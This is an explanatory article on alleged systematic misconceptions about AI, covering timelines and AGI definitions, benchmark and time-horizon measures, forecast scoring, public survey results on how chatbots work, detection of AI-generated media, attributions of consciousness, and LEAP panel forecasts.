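# Systematic misconceptions about AI timelines and capabilities among the public and advocacy communities

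## What counts as a systematic error about AI

A systematic misconception about artificial intelligence (AI) is a mistaken belief that most members of a group share, or an estimate that most of them get wrong in the same direction. Accusations of such misconceptions have become common since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some people think the public and parts of the AI world expect far too much of the technology, while others think most people have not noticed how capable it already is. Both could be right, about different people or about the same people on different questions.

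Four overlapping groups make or face most of these accusations. The general public encounters AI mainly through chatbots, other consumer products and the news. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of it prioritizes existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power over its future. AI safety campaigners, who include many EA members and many people outside the movement, press governments to regulate or halt the development of stronger systems. The fourth group is critics who think that both companies and safety advocates oversell AI.

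Some of those critics write as friends of EA. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) argues that the movement wrongly treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as imminent, where AGI is roughly AI as able as skilled people at most mental work. Bouchard also says that EA members mistake scores on contrived tests for practical ability and push back their forecasts when their predictions fail. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that before ChatGPT the funder expected advanced AI too late, with a median more than 30 years away, and put the chance of "utter AI ruin" too low, at under 10%.

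The main allegations run as follows, with no judgement yet on whether many people hold each belief or whether it is false.

| Alleged overstatements | Alleged understatements |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbots think and want things much as people do. | Chatbots are "just autocomplete" and understand nothing. |
| A chatbot remembers everything its user tells it. | A chatbot remembers nothing, and can only repeat its training text. |
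| AGI will arrive within a few years. | AGI is many decades away, or impossible. |
| A system that scores well on a test can do the matching job. | A system that fails at a task today will go on failing at it. |
| AI will probably destroy humanity. | Talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction. |
| AI is already wiping out jobs, swinging elections and draining water supplies. | AI will change work and public life very little. |

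*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a chapter on AI in democratic deliberation, distinguishes overclaiming about AI from underclaiming, and links underclaiming to looking only at current systems and missing their steady improvement. One person can do both. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants tended to overestimate AI agents, but underestimated them after a first experience that exposed a weakness.

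Several entries in the table are slogans, which are hard to mark right or wrong. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds some truth in each of the popular ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. But it is a mistake to infer the limits of a finished product from that training, because companies train the model further and then connect it to search engines, databases and other tools. Conversely, a system's competence at a task is real but does not show that it has beliefs or desires. Someone who calls a chatbot "autocomplete" may mean the true statement about training or the false one about the product, so researchers have to establish which is meant before counting a survey answer as an error.

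### Timelines, AGI, benchmarks and time horizons

An **AI timeline** is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* describes timelines as a very common topic among effective altruists (EAs). People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA, examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for short timelines. Kokotajlo's single likeliest year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. He therefore gives a 73% chance that 2028 will end without such a system,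 yet most people who had heard only "2028" would then say his prediction had failed.

Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. But he is forecasting something different: AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The eight-year difference between the two medians is therefore not an eight-year disagreement.

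The term **AGI** causes the same problem. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most non-physical work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it more strictly, as human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Under less demanding definitions, AGI already exists, as a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that is plain to see from the valley, although climbers who walk into it cannot agree on when they entered. Two people may therefore agree about everything current systems can do and still disagree on whether AGI exists.

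A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. Scores can be too high if the test questions were in a model's training data, a problem called data contamination. Uncontaminated scores are also limited by what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice.

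The **time horizon** is a more recent measure that is easy to misread. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

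A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take on a task, not how long the AI works alone; the AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an employee who knows it well, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

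### Three standards for calling a belief wrong

The simplest standard for error is a factual question with a known answer, such as whether a chatbot remembers conversations. As Lin describes current systems, the numerical weights that make up a model stay fixed once training ends, so a chatbot's model does not learn during a conversation. The product around it may keep notes on the user, and the company may store the conversation and use it to train a later model. It is therefore wrong to believe that the model itself learns during each chat, but people who use a product with a memory feature are also wrong if they believe that chatbots remember nothing. A fair survey question has to name the date and either the product or the mechanism, because the correct answers change quickly.

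The standard for beliefs about the future is the **resolved question**, a forecasting question whose outcome is now known, so that forecasts can be scored. It needs a deadline and a test for what counts as "yes", both set beforehand. Bouchard gives an example in which the test was unclear. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September, but left unclear whose code he meant. When critics called this a miss, he replied that it was true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Organisers of forecasting contests try to remove such ambiguities in advance, as in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which set experts in various fields against superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts.

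Claims about what AI does for its users, or does better than people, need a controlled test. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the difference in their results shows what the AI contributed. The results depend heavily on the study's design. In 2018 researchers announced that machine translation had reached parity with human translators, but later work traced that finding to flaws in the experimental setup. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* adds that the same claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. A good test can show that a claim was false of one system on one set of tasks, but people who still cite the test years later may be wrong about newer systems.

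None of these standards applies to a claim such as "AGI will arrive in 2035". People can give better or worse reasons for it, but it remains an open disagreement until 2035.

### Why disagreement, worry and values are not errors in themselves

A gap between the public's answers and the experts' average does not by itself show that the public is wrong, though it is commonly counted as error. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that American economists and the American public disagreed systematically about how the economy works. Before attributing the gap to public error, Caplan tested whether the economists' own interests could explain all of it, and rejected that explanation; he then checked their political ideology and party loyalties. The concern about self-interest is stronger for AI, where many experts work for companies that sell it. Experts also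 cannot yet know the answer to a question about the future. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers' timelines shortened by about 30%, so a member of the public who disagreed with the 2022 average may have held a view that experts later moved towards.

Sometimes words like "unlikely" are too vague to show whether people disagree with experts. Bouchard cites a survey of AI experts in which 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one reader thought "unlikely" could mean a probability above 10%, and another pointed out that people attach very different numbers to such words. The survey result therefore doesn't show whether an EA member who puts the chance at 15% disagrees with most of those experts.

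Worry is even harder to interpret. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, describes what he calls the prevailing view of disputes over nuclear waste and pesticides, which is that experts count a narrow range of harms, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether the authorities have earned their trust and what future generations will face. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, replies in effect that people make many plain mistakes about risk and that policy should follow the statistical evidence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A claim that AI will cause a million deaths next year is a forecast, which can be checked when the year ends. But someone who says they are very worried about AI may assign the same probabilities as a calm neighbour and care more about who is taking the risk on whose behalf.

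Arguments about priorities also often depend on values. Another commenter on Bouchard's post argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify EA's current spending on it. The reply was that this depends on what else the money could do, for example against nuclear war, and on how bad the other catastrophes would be. Both sides could accept the 10% estimate and still disagree about the spending. Showing that either side had made an error about timelines would require showing that its probability estimate was wrong.

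### Systematic error and scatter

Suppose a new AI model scores 70% on a benchmark, and two groups of five people had forecast the score. Each person's signed error is their forecast minus the actual score, so it is negative if they underestimated the model. The absolute error is the signed error without its sign.

| | Forecasts (%) | Signed errors (points) | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
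| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 45, 50, 60, 60, 65 | −25, −20, −10, −10, −5 | −14 | 14 |
| Group B | 50, 60, 65, 85, 90 | −20, −10, −5, +15, +20 | 0 | 14 |

The typical member's forecast was off by the same amount in both groups. Group B's errors cancelled out, so its average forecast was exactly right. Only group A made a systematic error, because everyone in it guessed too low and averaging does not correct that.

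Averages can hide misleading differences between individual forecasts. If four people had said 70% and a fifth had said 5%, the average signed error would have been −13, almost the same as group A's, even though four of the five were exactly right. A single benchmark also can't show that a group habitually guesses too low. All five members of group A may have guessed too low because of the same unforeseeable advance, and they might guess too high next time.

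### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts take the form of a probability that something will happen, and for these the usual measure is the Brier score. In the version that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends for yes-or-no questions, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of questions, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A person who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on that question, and one who gave 60% scores 0.16. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

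Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by honestly stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is p, a forecaster who states f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Stating p makes the first term zero, but the second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so even a perfect judge of probabilities scores above zero on uncertain questions. The meteorologist Glenn Brier stressed this incentive when he introduced the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), remarking that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself. His original formula adds up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to check which scale a study uses.

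They also need to know how hard the questions were. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. That comparison shows the forecaster's skill. A score of 0.095 is not evidence of skill by itself, because anybody who keeps saying 5% on questions where "yes" is very rare will score lower than 0.095.

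**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events happen. Brier checked the calibration of a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common when the forecaster gave it a higher chance, but when he put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He was overconfident, which could only be seen across a series of forecasts.

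A single surprise does not show that a forecaster is systematically wrong about AI. It refutes a forecast only if that forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an AI achievement a 10% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that question is a poor 0.81, yet one in ten such events should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated. Over ten independent questions of that kind, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one such surprise. Six or more surprises in twenty would be stronger evidence of error, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have that many only about 1% of the time. But these calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often are not. One improvement in training can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month, so a forecaster who missed that one improvement will appear to have made a dozen separate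 errors.

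## What the public thinks AI is and what it can do now

Most polls about AI ask for opinions, but one from August 2025 included factual questions. Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighting the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their analysis concentrated on attitudes, but they also published the full data, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to count how many people answered the factual questions correctly.

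| Question | Right answer | Commonest wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do chatbots do? | They write and answer questions with text: 86% | They play video games, or they control robots: 5% each |
| How does AI learn to write? | It reads huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers write rules for it: 33% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it a question? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45% |
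| What is an AI "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | The AI creates images in its mind: 21% |

On the third question, another 21% thought that the AI follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought that a hidden person writes each answer. The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people who didn't know had to pick an answer anyway. Random guessing would have given 25% correct answers, so 28% is barely better than guessing. But the errors were systematic, since nearly half the sample chose the database and hardly anyone chose the hidden person.

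Regular users of AI did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. Frequent users were more likely than others to know how AI learns to write. On hallucinations, 49% of users and 52% of non-users answered correctly, a gap too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size. Chatbot use has since grown. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Searchlight results give little reason to expect that this growth has corrected the database idea, but the question would have to be asked again to find out.

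### How far "it looks it up" is wrong

Many chatbots now search the web, so the popular belief that they look up answers in a database is partly right. When someone asks such a chatbot about this morning's news, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds the text it retrieves to the model's input. The model then writes a reply using both that text and its training. The software looks up source material rather than a finished answer, and the model can still misreport that material.

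The words "exact answer" therefore make the database option wrong. Yet none of the four options described searching the web and then composing a reply, so someone who had watched a chatbot list the websites it was consulting might reasonably have chosen the database as the nearest match. The other two wrong answers can't be explained this way. Older customer service bots did work from scripts, but Searchlight asked about tools like ChatGPT. A cautious count would therefore treat the 27% of the public who chose those two answers as plainly mistaken, along with an unknown share of the 45% who chose the database.

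Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, because they believe the answers are verified facts. That is plausible, but he did not compare these people's trust with anyone else's. Americans as a whole do not trust AI very much. In Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags*, 51% of adults said they could trust AI to give correct information only some of the time, and 12% said none of the time. The Pew Research Center found that among Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot.

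These figures also cast doubt on Mishra's reading of the hallucination question, which he takes to show that about half the public does not know AI can make things up. It may only show that they do not know the term. If more than 60% of adults think AI is unreliable, many who have never heard of hallucinations have presumably noticed the mistakes.

People can misunderstand how chatbots work and still use them well. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from their own internet searches.

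### Ratings of what AI can do

Questions about what AI can do go out of date faster than questions about how it works. Before ChatGPT appeared, the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, wrote a 20-question true-or-false quiz, which a polling firm gave to 1,547 US adults. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* that only 16% got the 12 correct answers needed to pass. The quiz marked participants wrong for thinking that AI could write basic software by itself, as 79% did, or transcribe conversations as well as an adult, as 64% did. Both answers would be correct today, and AI agents now write much more than basic programs.

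The question was about the systems of the time, so the 79% overestimated AI, although the same answer is correct now. Other items never had a firm answer. The quiz treated "AI can understand cause and effect" as false, but the answer depends on what counts as understanding. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, was unsure whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. He had helped develop a system that matched radiologists in research, but such systems often did worse outside the laboratory.

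In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI was better or worse than people at answering several kinds of question.

| Kind of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Needs complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Needs creativity | 25% | 37% |

The question in the first row comes closest to having a right answer. A good chatbot can give passable answers about tax law, botany and Hungarian grammar, and hardly anyone can do all three. The 18% who rated AI worse look mistaken, unless they were thinking of the facts it invents. For complex reasoning, the right answer depends on the problem and on the people being compared with AI. AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, so anyone who thinks AI reasons worse than people at mathematics is out of date, but YouGov's question did not specify a subject.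 If these answers are systematically wrong, they are more likely to underestimate AI than to overestimate it.

Other results from the poll suggest that such ratings shouldn't be taken too literally. Asked about thinking in general, 33% of respondents said that AI was better than the average person and 29% said that it was worse, a lead of 4 points for AI. But AI's lead was 13 points over Democrats and 15 over Republicans, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller lead because so many Americans belong to one of the two parties. YouGov found that supporters of each party gave the other side lower ratings. Many of the 52% who said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump were probably giving their opinion of Trump.

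On all three kinds of question, heavy users rated AI higher than people who rarely or never use it. They may know more about what current products can do, or they may just like them more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, scored Americans on their knowledge of AI and asked how much they thought they knew. Frequent users and people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to hold views on regulation similar to those of people with low scores. This is a reason not to treat claimed experience as a measure of knowledge, though it does not show that these groups scored badly.

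The public and specialists can disagree about whether AI is creative without either side being wrong. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them European. They found that 74% of the public respondents strongly believed that AI is incapable of creativity, compared with 32% of the practitioners. They recruited people through university email lists, Reddit and a survey exchange site, so the percentages are weak evidence about any national population. They also suggest that practitioners may count any new and unusual output as creative, while other people expect intention and lived experience, in which case the two groups could judge the same AI-written poem differently.

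### Recognising AI-made text, images and voices

People who expect to spot AI-made material easily are assuming that it still looks or sounds artificial. Researchers can test this assumption by mixing human and AI material and asking people which is which. If half the items are AI-made, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 such experiments published in 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could do so. Six studies, with 916 participants, suggested that they could. Results depended on the material. Of the 34 accuracy estimates Ramos calculated, all three for voices were statistically above 50%, as were three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text.

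The result for text is weaker than it looks because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges, not the number of items they judged, and several studies had fewer than ten judges. In one, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Nobody gets such figures by luck over dozens of statements, but with only two judges, Ramos's method cannot distinguish their result from chance. The review is good evidence that most people do poorly on most text, but it does little to show that nobody can do well.

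Warning people that they might be talking to a chatbot can also help them judge whether they are. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants who had this warning were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. People who read AI text in everyday life usually get no warning.

Some of the errors are systematic. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people looking at everyday scenes correctly identified 80% of real photographs but only 58% of AI-generated images. For more specialised scenes, the figures were 79% and 40%. Participants were much more likely to mistake an AI image for a photograph than the reverse. After they had seen some examples, their accuracy on AI images rose from 42% to 56%. Ramos's review includes an even clearer case, in which 20 university instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations.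 To score that far below 50%, they must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of text and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

People who are poor at spotting AI-generated content hold a misconception only if they think they are better at it than they are. Someone who says "I can't tell" and then guesses has made no mistake about AI. Many studies that readers cite as evidence of overconfidence never measured it. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, hypothesized that most people overestimate their ability, but he did not ask participants how confident they were. In his online test, 165 users sorted portraits as real or AI-generated with 54% accuracy. He picked the most convincing of several AI images for each prompt, as people often do when choosing what to post, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been.

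Experiments that measured confidence mostly found that people were overconfident. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small study of the synthetic voices that telephone scammers might use, listeners were right only 37.5% of the time but often reported moderate to high confidence. They were sometimes sure that a human recording was AI or that an AI recording was human, though just over half said their confidence fell during the task. Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) watched two sets of real and faked videos, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy on both. More confident participants were more accurate on one set but not on the other.

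Earlier research mostly supports this. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Labajová, which found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could recognise AI-generated content and how well they did. According to *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people tend to be overconfident about detecting faked videos, although some researchers have found a modest link between confidence and accuracy.

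The size of the error is still uncertain. Someone guessing between two options should report a 50% chance of being right, but "moderate to high" confidence on a rating scale does not translate into a percentage. *Fooling the Mind Twice* collected one confidence rating per set of videos, after participants had finished the set, so it warns against treating the gap between confidence and accuracy as a full test of calibration. People tested alone also lack the help they might seek elsewhere. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious material together, and suggests that such groups may succeed where individuals fail.

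### Whether people think AI is conscious

Researchers who study consciousness in AI usually mean phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system, as there is something it is like to feel pain. In mid-2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the US, stratified to resemble the population, about ChatGPT. Participants read a short description of it and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). Sixty-seven percent chose a number above 1, and those who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. News reports often state that most people already think chatbots have phenomenal consciousness, a claim that comes from this survey.

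In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, made a similarly strong claim. The study's design supports neither statement, because it counts anyone who chose 2 out of 100 among the two thirds, even though that person was nearly certain that ChatGPT feels nothing.

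In a later survey, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 57% rated ChatGPT above 1, but the median rating was 6 out of 100. Participants gave it an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning and planning but 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear, so few of them seem to have taken its fluent conversation as a sign that it has emotions.

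Fewer people say yes when asked more directly whether AI is sentient. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) found that about 17% of 1,344 US adults surveyed in November 2026 thought some current AIs were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021. Tens of millions of Americans started using chatbots between those two surveys. The share who saw AI as having feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but returned to its 2021 level by 2026.

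The best comparison with specialists comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025). In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience for both groups as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI would have subjective experience by certain dates, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach certain levels.

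| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the overall forecasts of the public and AI researchers. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was higher, at 25% against the researchers' 10%. The researchers' median for the present was 1%, so at least half of those who answered this version gave a probability of 1% or more. The reports about ChatGPT counted any answer above the minimum as belief. By that standard, most AI researchers believe in AI consciousness too, which would be an absurd description of people who mostly think it very unlikely.

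Some scholars still regard the public's answers as a mistake. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* calls them "over-attribution" because chatbots have no body, no emotional grounding and no known physical basis for experience. Most experts doubt that current AI is conscious, but their doubt rests on disputed theories of consciousness. No accepted test could settle the question, whereas inspecting a chatbot's software would settle whether it reads from a script. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes a passage that leaves open whether pure thought, without any sensations, could be conscious. Both groups in the Dreksler survey gave only a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI had subjective experience.

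Philosophers disagree about lesser mental states as well. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish inflationists, who think it is right to attribute at least some everyday mental states to language models, from deflationists, who think it is never right. Researchers who marked every "yes" to a survey question about these states as wrong would be taking the deflationists' side without an argument.

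Even if nobody can refute the belief that an AI system is conscious, people can hold it for bad reasons. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from what leads people to think it is, and describes an earlier survey about what leads them to think so. Respondents' impressions depended less on how much a chatbot seemed to know than on whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion, which a model can learn to imitate from human writing. The same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less, so the public does not lean uniformly in one direction.

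## When the public expects advanced AI, and how the question shapes the answer

Most forecasts about advanced AI can't be checked yet, but surveys can show whether the public expects it sooner or later than experts do. The published results appear to conflict. When researchers ask Americans about measurable achievements, such as how long a programming task AI can complete, most answers imply slower progress than experts expect. But the typical answer has been as short as two years when researchers simply ask when AGI will arrive.

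### Who answers the LEAP surveys

Most of the evidence that the public expects slower progress comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, started LEAP in June 2025 and sends its panelists five or six forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the three groups who answered the first surveys.

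| Group | Number | Who they are | Median time per survey | Pay per survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 339 | 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists | 44 minutes | $167 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Mostly from the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament | 90 minutes | $83 |
| US public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier research | 29 minutes | $8 |

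The institute gives its panelists more help than most opinion polls give respondents. It tells them in advance how it will decide each outcome, and it supplies background figures. For example, panelists who forecast the spread of driverless taxis first read that these provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy.

To make the public group resemble the country, the institute recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school. It then weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting cannot correct for an unusual willingness to spend half an hour on forecasting questions, so LEAP's public group is probably more attentive than the actual public. Murphy and colleagues compared members who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had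 not, and found that neither group systematically expected more progress. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the public's forecasts, although everyone compared had volunteered for this kind of research.

The expert group may also be biased, because 28% of the experts who responded had some tie to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of these respondents to match the invitation list, and the overall results barely changed.

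### Slower progress on most measurable questions

Murphy and colleagues compared the public's forecasts with experts' on 14 questions from the first three surveys where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Across the 68 forecasts compared, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%, with no statistically significant difference in the rest. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with the public's median of 10%. For the share of ride-hailing trips provided by driverless cars that year, the experts' median was 20% and the public's was 12%.

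The public expected more from AI than the experts did on some short-term questions. The public's median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, while the experts' median was 1.6%. For 2040, the experts' median was higher, at 25% compared with the public's 15%.

The groups differ, but their forecasts overlap heavily. Across the 68 forecasts, when a randomly chosen expert was compared with a randomly chosen member of the public, the expert was 16 percentage points more likely to predict faster progress than slower progress. Leaving ties aside, the expert gave the faster forecast in about 58 of every 100 such pairs. With 1,400 people in one group, even a modest difference easily reaches statistical significance, so the 71% shows how consistent the gap is but is a poor guide to its size.

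The gap was larger in the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of METR's time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate instead of the more familiar 50%. It also repeats the first survey's question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
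| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Median year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Average impact level by 2040, as forecast in mid-2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 | 7.18 |
| Average impact level by 2040, as forecast in spring 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 | 7.25 |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but were up to nine years apart on the eight-hour mark. No steady trend fits both of the public's medians, though the two need not come from the same person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so a forecast of 3 hours by December meant that the horizon would double in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half further doublings, so reaching 8 hours in 2037 would mean one doubling about every seven years. Perhaps people extended a recent trend when they forecast a number for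 the near future, but relied on a general sense that big changes take a decade when they forecast a date.

METR's next measurement made the earlier dates look more accurate. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median for the end of the year. Murphy and colleagues thought horizons had probably been growing fourfold to tenfold a year. Even at fourfold growth, the record would pass eight hours around the start of 2027. All three medians therefore implied a slowdown, and the public's implied by far the largest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI had already outpaced most panelists' near-term benchmark forecasts in late 2025.

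The impact levels in the table come from the "technological Richter scale", which the statistician Nate Silver modeled on the scale for earthquakes. Silver's scale is roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies a technology's impact on society.

| Level | Technology of the... | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | year | The video cassette recorder |
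| 7 | decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists divided 100% probability among the six levels, and the institute calculated each person's average level. The experts' figure rose by 0.20 in nine months, equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. The superforecasters' figure rose by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07.

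As a result, the public was further behind the specialists in 2026 than in 2025, and its gap with superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Many experts and superforecasters had changed their minds about which level was most likely. Among experts who took both surveys, the share who favoured "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in the first survey to "technology of the century" in the second.

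None of this shows that the public's impact forecasts are wrong. The institute regards the question as inherently subjective and will never score it. People could see the same AI systems in 2040 and still disagree about whether AI's effect on society resembled that of electricity or credit cards.

### AGI in 2050, or in two years

In the eighth survey, the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. The AI system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than an employee who outperforms 90% of their profession, by 2025 standards. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

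Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

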